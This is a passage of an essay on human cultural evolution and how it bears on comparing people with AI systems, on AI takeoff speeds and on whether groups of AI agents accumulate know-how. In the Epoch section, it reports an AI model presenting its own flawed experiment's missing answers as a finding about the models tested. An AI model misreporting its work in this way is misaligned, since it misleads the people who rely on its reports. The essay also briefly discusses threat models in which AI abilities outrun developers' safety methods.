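The case is also a problem for measures that count only words. A child who has met hardly any language can still learn to dress, find the way home and use tools by watching and doing. A word count leaves out this learning, so it would make the child seem almost infinitely efficient.

A child without a shared language also misses much ordinary company and teaching, so it's hard to tell which loss caused the difficulties. Some neuroscientists think that language serves communication and that thought doesn't depend on it. They have found that the brain areas active when people listen or read show little activity when people do arithmetic or think about other minds. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language could help build an ability that later works without it. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse at some reasoning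 puzzles but have no marked trouble understanding what other people think, perhaps because they learned to long before.

AlphaZero, by contrast, became stronger than any human player with almost no inherited know-how. This DeepMind program, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It had the rules but no human games to learn from. So in some fields, great skill doesn't require culture.

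But AlphaZero had to do the searching itself, and played about 44 million games of chess in training. A grandmaster who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000, about a three-hundredth as many. Measured by games played, the grandmaster learns much more efficiently. However, the grandmaster has also studied openings and endgames that other people worked out over centuries. AlphaZero had none of that help, though it did inherit the rules and a learning method that people had designed. Zador uses Go to make a similar point about genomes. An instruction to find the best Go-playing network is very short, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of work.

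Such a search is practical in chess because a computer can play a game very quickly and the rules determine who won. People who live on bitter cassava can't test millions of ways of preparing it, because each test would take months and might poison someone. They have to rely on what earlier generations found out.

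## Comparing one person with one AI system

A grandmaster who plays AlphaZero brings centuries of other people's analysis to the board. An adult in a study comparing people with AI models brings even more inherited knowledge. To work out 47 × 36 on paper, for example, we use a place-value number system that began in India and a method we learned at school. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna list many other abilities that vary between cultures, including memory and spatial thinking, as well as susceptibility to visual illusions. So researchers who test "humans" are measuring people together with what a particular society has taught them.

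"One AI system" is no clearer as a unit. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. If 1,000 people each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of seeing how to solve a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But a thousand copies of one model have all had the same training, so if one has a blind spot, the others probably have it too.

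### The rise in IQ scores

A person's IQ score can depend heavily on the society they live in. Average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, or about 30 points in all, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Test publishers regularly reset the average to 100, with a standard deviation of 15, so the rise shows up only when people take old tests. By today's standards, the average person of a hundred years ago would have scored 70, and half the population would have scored below that, compared with about 2% now. Since it plainly isn't true that half of our great-grandparents were unable to run their own lives, the tests can't be measuring a fixed ability to think.

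Muthukrishna and Henrich propose that IQ measures access to a society's stock of know-how, in particular the skills and ways of thinking that help people succeed at school and work in Western industrial societies. They cite a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, where each extra year added an estimated 3.7 IQ points. At that rate, six more years of school would account for about 22 of the 30 points, though each year may not add the same amount.

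A study of the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, compared villages with and without schools. Age accounted for 52% of the variation in test scores among children who could go to school, but less than 1% among those who couldn't. A 15-year-old surely knows and understands more than a seven-year-old, so the test seems to have missed most of what the unschooled children were learning. Villages with schools may differ from the others in other ways, and Muthukrishna and Henrich say that more evidence is needed to rule this out.

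Schooling doesn't easily explain why scores also rose a great deal on Raven's test, in which people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Schools don't teach this, and psychologists once hoped the test was free of culture. Flynn argued that modern life had changed people's habits of thought. A person in 1900, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. People today tend to say that both are mammals, which is the kind of answer that earns points on the tests. Muthukrishna and Henrich similarly treat the skill that Raven's test measures as a style of thinking that people pick up from their culture.

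The main rival explanations are better food and health, smaller families, and more practice at taking tests. Genetic change is an unlikely cause. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that scores among Norwegian conscripts rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell, and that both trends appeared even between brothers. Nutrition probably doesn't explain the fall, since Norwegians were hardly eating worse, but it could explain part of the earlier rise. That part would then have come from healthier brains and not from inherited know-how.

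Culture can contribute a lot to IQ even though studies of relatives often find that IQ is quite heritable. Heritability is the share of the *variation* within a group that is associated with genetic differences. If every child in a country gets the same schooling, schooling can raise all their scores without explaining any of the differences between them. Uchiyama and colleagues therefore expect heritability to vary between societies and over time as culture changes, even if people's genes stay the same.

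### Four comparisons

Whether people or AI systems perform better depends on how much culture and help each is allowed. Four comparisons are especially useful.

| Human side | AI side | What the comparison is good for |
|---|---|---|
| An untaught person | An untrained model given similar data | Comparing methods of learning |
| An educated person working alone | One copy of a trained model working alone | Comparing knowledge and skill on set problems |
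| A person with tools and colleagues | A model with software, search and people to consult | Deciding who should do a job |
| A whole field | All the copies in use, and the people who direct them | Predicting how fast knowledge will grow |

Almost no one is completely untaught, so researchers study toddlers or train models on about as many words as a child encounters. Even an ape's abilities depend on its community. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe an experiment in which wild chimpanzees could get honey out of holes drilled in logs. Chimpanzees from communities that already used dipping sticks made sticks to get the honey, but those from communities without the custom failed. When the experimenters left a stick in the hole for them, they ignored it or threw it away.

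Exams and AI benchmarks usually use the second comparison. It is a good test of what a person or model knows, but high scores don't guarantee inventions. Muthukrishna and Henrich report that IQ correlates at only 0.20 with measures of creativity. An employer would learn more from the third comparison, because real jobs involve asking questions, looking things up and fixing mistakes.

Results for individuals and for a field can go in opposite directions. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity quotes a study of AI in science which found that scientists who use AI have more impact, but science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics because AI-assisted work concentrates in areas with plenty of data. Fully connected groups in the remedy game similarly narrowed their search.

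Many arguments about AI mix up these comparisons. Einstein stands out among all the physicists of a century, so it is unfair to dismiss a model because it hasn't matched him. It is just as misleading to conclude from a model's exam results that it could replace a hospital doctor, who works with nurses, equipment and patients who leave out relevant details.

### Language models as cultural technologies

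The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, objects to all such contests because she thinks a language model is a cultural technology, like writing or print, and so the wrong kind of thing to compare with a person. Her collaborator, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), writes that culture always takes some outward form, such as speech or a drawing, as it passes from one mind to another. He defines a cultural technology as something that changes how this happens.

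In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also compare models with markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product but leaves out almost all the detail. A model likewise condenses an enormous body of text, and people can then rework the result, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants and from the people who rated the model's answers during training.

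Gopnik's favourite illustration is the folktale of stone soup, which she told at an event supported by the John Templeton Foundation. Travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and the villagers add carrots, onions and chicken until the soup is good. The stones represent the learning algorithm, and the villagers' ingredients represent human writing. Gopnik used the story again in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026).

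As part of this view, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that models are superb at passing on what others believe but aren't trained to find out what is true. Children do both. They copy adults, sometimes down to pointless details, but they also try things out and change their minds. Culture needs both abilities, because copying is useful only if someone discovers things worth copying.

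They tested this with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but won't help; a round-bottomed teapot, which will; and a stove. In one part of the study, participants chose the object that went best with the compass (the ruler), and in the other, the object that would do the job (the teapot). Forty-two children, aged three to seven, and 30 adults took part.

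| | Chose the associated object when asked | Chose the useful object when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that it kept choosing the ruler, as Yiu and colleagues predicted. But GPT-4, released only a few months later, scored just nine points below the children. Such fast improvement is hard to explain if learning from text and images cannot produce this ability. The task is also a modest test of innovation, because the experimenters have already narrowed the answer to three objects.

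Developers have since begun training models to solve problems in mathematics and programming, with a computer checking the answers, as well as to predict text. Yiu and colleagues count some systems that learn by trial and reward as truth-seeking, so a model trained in both ways no longer fits neatly on one side of their distinction.

### Discoveries in 2026

A technology that only passes on what people already know could not settle an open question. The invariant subspace problem had been open for decades. It concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every well-behaved operator keeps the points of some smaller slice of the space, other than the single point zero, within that slice. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. Its Claude model had constructed an operator with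 no such slice, and the company's researchers had confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the proof passed three separate computer checkers and that the formal statement matches the original problem.

A few weeks earlier, Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a more than 160-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines and six checkers accept it, but nobody can explain why it works. Mathematicians are somewhat like a cook with a recipe for bitter cassava. They can safely use the result, but they can't yet learn from the proof how to get further results.

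AI models also pass on a lot of existing knowledge. Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. Finding forgotten answers is useful and is what one would expect of a cultural technology, but it doesn't explain the other 18 solutions.

People's inventions consist largely of older parts, so if recombination counts as discovery when Darwin or Wallace does it, it should also count when a model does it. By that standard, the new proofs can be discoveries even if they merely recombine techniques from the mathematical papers in the training data, as a defender of Gopnik's view might say.

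Mathematics is an especially favourable field for AI. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that a mathematical "experiment" is cheap, fast and digital, whereas an AI system working in a laboratory has to wait for cells to grow. A model can try many ideas and keep the ones that survive checking, much as people with the shuffled sliders could improve without understanding. Where attempts can't be checked quickly, a model needs better judgment about which ideas to pursue.

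Tests by the research group Epoch AI suggest that this judgment is still weak. Its staff gave models some of their own regular work, from graphic design to planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average and did worst on open-ended tasks. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment that gave the models being tested too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a finding about the models' abilities.

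By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best score to 82%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. This is good evidence for something like Gopnik's view in the third comparison, where a person has tools and colleagues, although that view no longer holds in mathematics.

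In a second Epoch test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a new technique for training AI that would work as well as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the models' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. The test is biased against the models because it compares them with one of a large field's successes. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably have fallen short too, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with a typical researcher. The mathematical results are biased in the models' favor, because solved problems make the news and failed attempts usually don't.

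At the Templeton event, Gopnik said she would see AI differently if a system could "explore the actual external world autonomously" and change its mind as a result. The new proofs don't meet this condition, since none required contact with the physical world. But they show that it is too strict a test of whether a system can discover things. Gopnik's account still describes well where models get most of their knowledge and why they have so much of it.

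Farrell and Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Finding a proof has little bearing on whether a model is such an agent, because it doesn't require goals of one's own. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues had already allowed that an artificial system could in principle have a person's truth-finding abilities, but they said all existing systems were very far from it.

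### From apes to humans, and from AI to what?

The choice of comparison also affects forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, treats human evolution as evidence about how AI will develop, notably in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). One version of the argument goes like this:

1. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six or seven million years ago. Our brains are about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but have much the same general layout.
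2. People have built cities and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing remotely similar.
3. So a fairly small change in a mind can bring a huge jump in what it can do.
4. The same is true of artificial minds, and engineers can change these much faster than evolution changed brains.
5. So AI could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps with little warning.

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, rejects the move from the second step to the third. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation rather than our brains. Hundreds of thousands of people, drawing on centuries of science, made the Moon landing possible, so it is weak evidence of the power of one human brain. A fairer comparison would be between a chimpanzee and an untaught person, neither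 of whom could reach the Moon. The toddlers in Leipzig, who only tied with chimpanzees on physical tasks, fit this objection well. Chollet concludes that a single AI system could not make itself vastly more intelligent just by thinking, any more than a single person could.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans was large but doubts that it will happen again with AI. He points out in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build up culture. Humans are much less far ahead at the things chimpanzees did evolve to do. When selection began to favour culture, many easy improvements were available, and ability rose quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each new system as useful as possible, so they should find most of the easy improvements along the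 way. Progress would then be more gradual, though still fast by normal standards. In Christiano's "slow takeoff", the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a different argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that its developers' safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope says that before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, because genes can't record it. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge began to accumulate, so human abilities would have taken off even if individual brains had barely improved. That gain was available only once, and AI developers can't repeat it by giving their systems inherited knowledge, because language models already start with it.

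### Did a small change make culture possible?

The strongest reply to all three is that culture itself needs explaining. Apes brought up among people can match toddlers on some social tests, but none has gone on to learn what a ten-year-old learns at school, so something about the human brain must be different. If that difference was small, such as a slight improvement in copying, then a small change in a mind led to a huge jump in ability through culture, and Yudkowsky's third step would still hold.

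Muthukrishna's simulation of brain evolution gives this reply some support. Culture became cumulative in the simulation only when copying was almost perfect, so a small improvement near that point could make an enormous difference. But brains grew so much that the change may not have been small. It also may not have started in the brain, if Migliano and Vinicius are right that networks between camps came first.

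Even if a small change did make culture possible, its effects took a long time to appear. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Someone testing individual people soon after the change might have found them only a little more capable than their parents. The large gains came later, as populations kept adding to what they knew. For AI, this history is better evidence that a small change can have vast consequences than that one mind can suddenly leap ahead.

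Each of the three critics' arguments also has a more specific problem. Chollet is right that people depend on civilisation, but a model has already learned much of what civilisation has written down, and very large numbers of its copies can work at once. His claim that science advances at a roughly steady pace however many people work on it is hard to reconcile with mathematics in 2026. According to Novaknown, OpenAI alone released 722 AI-written papers in October and quickly withdrew three of them.

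Christiano's argument depends on developers noticing the improvements that matter. Evolution did not favour cumulative culture for hundreds of millions of years, and developers might also overlook something because they train models largely on what they can measure. But unlike evolution, AI development involves thousands of engineers deliberately looking for such oversights.

Pope allows that AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems speed up AI research or choose their own training data. There may be a third way. If a copy of a model works something out during a task and loses it when the task ends, some learning is still wasted, as it was before people had culture. A reliable way for copies to keep and share what they learn could bring a second jump like the one Pope thinks culture brought to people.

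### What to watch for

If a small change in a single mind can cause a sudden jump in ability, tests of current models are a poor guide to what later models can do, and safety methods have to be ready before there is a clear sign that we need them. If human ability comes mostly from culture, researchers have more to observe in advance. They could track how many copies of a model are running, how accurately the copies pass on what they learn, and whether they try different things or all make the same mistakes. An individual model might change very little while the population of copies became much more capable.

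The cultural explanation is therefore less reassuring than it may seem. People took tens of thousands of years to build up their know-how partly because every new person had to learn it from the beginning. A mathematician takes about 25 years from birth to reach the edge of a research field. Once a model has reached that point, its owner can make another thousand copies of it the same day.

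## Do groups of AI agents accumulate know-how?

A thousand copies of a model form a collective brain only if what one copy works out reaches the others and they improve on it. AI has an advantage in two of the three influences on innovation that Muthukrishna and Henrich name. The copies are numerous, and a computer can copy a file without error, so transmission fidelity can be perfect. The third influence, transmission variance, may be low because all the copies had the same training.

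In Henrich's formula, perfect copying makes α zero, so average skill rises by β(0.577 + ln *N*) per generation, where *N* is the number of learners and β reflects the spread of their results. For 1,000 people, that is about 7.5β. If the results of 1,000 AI copies were spread only a tenth as widely as people's, the copies would gain 0.75β, less than the 1.27β that two people who copied perfectly would gain. The gain is proportional to the spread of results but grows only with the logarithm of the number of learners. However, a population that copies perfectly never loses a skill, and AI copies could get through many generations in the time people need for one.

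### How learning gets from one system to another

The simplest way for AI agents to accumulate know-how is through shared documents and code. An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running programs. Its weights (connection strengths) usually stay fixed while it works, so later agents can use what it learned only if it leaves a record. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a platform that keeps agents' solutions, failed attempts and discussions for others to build on.

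An agent can have a perfect copy of a file without understanding it. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated an imaginary alien. One agent saw the symptoms and the other knew the remedies, and in the hardest version they had only 150 characters per round for messages. When they could also discuss their methods between rounds, some pairs invented codes such as "@L12gA" for a whole procedure. The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of coded messages but none of the discussions.

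Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, but one code that worked in 94% of rounds for the original pair worked in at most 55% with a newcomer. An older model, Llama 3.3, never invented a code but learned to use some that a stronger model had invented, much as the chimpanzees at Chimfunshi learned a skill they had failed to invent. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. But the experiment replaced one agent once, so it tests only whether a code survives. It does not test whether a series of newcomers would improve the code beyond what one pair could do with the same computation.

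A second route is to train one model on another's output, which can pass on skills that nobody has written down. The risk is "model collapse". *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's output simplifies the world it describes, so a model trained on that output learns a distorted picture. If the process is repeated, the models can end up producing gibberish.

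The third route is to merge the weights of separately trained versions of a model. People can't acquire skills this way because their brains can't be merged.

### The equal-computation control

Ten agents may outperform one only because they do ten times as much computing. To show that a group accumulates know-how, researchers therefore need to compare it with a single agent given the same total computation.

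In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) works out what this means for debates, in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. A debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r* separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question, that comes to 20 attempts.

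Comparing a group with several independent attempts instead of one can reverse the result. In experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of agent groups. Of 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage over several independent attempts. Against these and other fairer baselines, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

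One reason is that agents with the same information can't learn anything new from each other by talking. They can only do more thinking, which a single agent could do too. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) likewise found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions with several steps when both were allowed the same number of thinking tokens. They expect groups to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text. Groups should also do better when each member has different evidence, but combining it takes some skill. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a puzzle among agents, debating worked better than voting, which took less computation, but the debate still did worse than guessing.

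These tests use short questions, which leave little time for know-how to build up. In tests on long projects, the single agent should also be allowed to keep notes. A second useful comparison is a group of the same size whose members can't see each other's work, because it isolates the effect of sharing.

### Agents that do research together

*AutoScientists* (2026) comes closest to making this second comparison. Its agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, scored by how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. From a starting score of 0.998, a team that shared its results reached 0.9777 in 71 experiments. The best of six agents working in isolation reached 0.9833, and the six ran 50 different experiments between them. The sharing team improved the score by 38% more, but it also ran 42% more experiments. Sharing may have helped, but its effect can't be separated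 from that of the extra experiments.

Agents in other teams have built on each other's work much more visibly. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a raw language model and 32 processors for 104 hours. The agents shared notes and partly trained models, and sometimes merged their models' weights. They raised the model's score on a set of tests from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. On tests the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. Every model that set a new best score after hour 21 combined training by several agents.

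Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had 13 agents work for nearly 12 days on giving a small language model good starting weights without training it. The agents had no manager, only a shared record of what everyone had tried. They made 1,703 contributions and closed 62% of the gap to a trained model of similar size. The best method built directly or indirectly on 145 earlier contributions.

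In both projects, later agents clearly surpassed earlier ones by building on their work, which is good evidence that AI agents can accumulate know-how. Neither project shows that they need to be a group to do it, because one agent with good notes might have done as well. Zhou and colleagues compare their team mainly with the developer's model, not with one agent that had all 32 processors, and Zhang and colleagues say that measuring the benefit of sharing would still require a comparison using equal computation.

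### Notes in a simulated world

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes agents that had no assigned problem. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. They had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 time steps, but they could leave written notes that outlasted them. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. A different language model then judged which notes drew on earlier ones.

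In the standard version, food was scarce and agents could read and edit the notes they found. The longest chain of notes, each building on the one before, averaged 175 notes. When food was plentiful and agents remembered more, the longest chain averaged 102. When instructions urged agents to be creative, they wrote many notes but neglected to eat, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average. Chains stayed short when agents couldn't see existing notes, as one would expect.

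A long chain of notes isn't necessarily a growing stock of know-how. Most notes contained nothing new. Populations that couldn't read notes lasted longer, averaging 2,251 steps against 1,671 in the standard version, perhaps because their agents had less to process. This difference is uncertain because each version was run only five times, but there is no sign that the notes helped agents stay alive. Mesoudi and Thornton's loose definition of cumulative culture still requires performance to improve. The main results don't compare the populations with a single agent given the same computation, and without an agreed goal it would be hard to say which had done better.

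### How alike the copies are

The lack of variety among language models is easier to measure. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as the most boring class they had ever taken. Some worked alone, some could use metaphors suggested by AI, and some wrote their own and got AI help only with explaining them. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others on the same topic, so a lower number means more variety.

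| How people wrote | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| With AI ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Own ideas, AI help with explaining | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The researchers then had three language models play each writer, using details such as the person's age, education and first language. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set. The most varied simulated set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75% of the variety of people working alone. Writing in the person's native language and translating afterwards increased variety, but the best score was still 0.528. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increased variety only until similarity had fallen to about 0.50. One model's similarity fell below that, but at a setting where a seventh of its words were gibberish.

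None of the metaphors in this study built on another, so the study can't show whether later agents would outperform a single agent given the same amount of computation. Variety of meaning is different from transmission variance, which is variation in the quality of results. A group needs some results that are better than the demonstrator's, but it also needs different ideas to recombine, and this study is evidence of a shortage of such ideas.

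### What AI does to human variety

People who get their ideas from the same few models may become more alike too. Readers who didn't know how the metaphors had been written rated those based on AI ideas as more fitting and better explained. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept AI help, even though it made the whole set less varied. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews signs of the same loss of variety in college essays, scientific writing and Reddit posts.

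Zhong and colleagues used Henrich's model to examine how AI use could affect cumulative culture. In one case, people use AI for advice, which lowers the copying loss α by 20% and the scatter β by 5%. In the other, AI does most of the work, which halves both. Halving both leaves their ratio unchanged, so a population still needs the same number of learners to keep a skill, but any improvement is half as fast. The people who let AI do most of the work do better at first because the average learner ends up closer to the best one. After 18 generations, the people who use AI for advice overtake them. The timing depends on the assumed percentages, and the model doesn't measure computation, so it can't show whether a group of AI agents would beat a single one.

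AI can also give people ideas they would rarely have on their own. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested when such ideas last. Its 1,155 participants earned points by choosing routes through networks, where the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Each of the 30 populations had five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were programs that had learned the task by trial and error. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to copy, without knowing which were programs.

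Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people still used it in the last generation, long after the programs had gone. The other six lost it. Max Planck Neuroscience's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution?* (2026) says that a machine's discovery will last only if people would struggle to make it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. Brinkmann and colleagues say that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, fails the condition that people can learn the discovery, because its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions.

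The experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but it couldn't test whether they can improve on one, because the programs had already found the best strategy. The programs also got more practice, with 1,000 networks in the time the first human players had to practise on six.

### Can designers add variety?

The best reason to think so is that identical copies diverge once they have different experiences. In the alien experiment, separate pairs of the same model invented different codes. The isolated agents in *AutoScientists* that made progress also took separate paths, though their final versions couldn't be combined. Designers could therefore keep copies apart for a while before letting them share, as Derex and Boyd did with the pairs in their remedy game. *TerraLingua* cites evidence that groups of language models, like groups of people, innovate most when they are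 only partly connected.

Designers can also steer agents away from ideas that many are already trying. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' project had concentrated on a few approaches for five days when the researchers added displays of neglected ones and told eight agents to read them first. Within a day, agents were trying changes to a part of the model they had neglected. Another option is to add people to the group. *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which 625 people or AI agents passed on and rewrote stories. Mixed networks produced more varied stories than networks of only people or only AI.

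The case against is that the easiest ways to make agents more varied have mostly disappointed. Simulated writers remained less varied than real ones even with personal details, other languages or higher temperatures. In *TerraLingua*, agents with assigned personalities wrote notes no more complex than those of agents without them. Sourati and colleagues argue that adjusting a model after its main training may change only the surface of what it writes. Using models from several companies may not help much either, since Dong and Yakura cite evidence that different families of models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. The four agents in Zhou and colleagues' project could choose any approach, but within an hour all of them were building on the same collection of training examples. They later tried alternatives but dropped them when the scores were lower.

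This evidence is strongest for tasks like writing metaphors, where a model gets no feedback that its first idea was poor. In research, a failed experiment can lead an agent to try something it would not have tried otherwise, and two copies that run different experiments will have different evidence to share. Low variance may therefore limit agents less when they can test their ideas.

Researchers could test this by giving the same total computation to each of four setups: one agent with its own notes, a group of isolated copies, a group of copies that share what they learn, and a sharing group made up of different models. If the sharing copies outperformed both the single agent and the isolated copies, that would be good evidence that a group of agents accumulates know-how in a way that one agent can't. If the mixed group did better still, and its models were no more capable on their own,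 the identical copies probably did worse because they varied too little.
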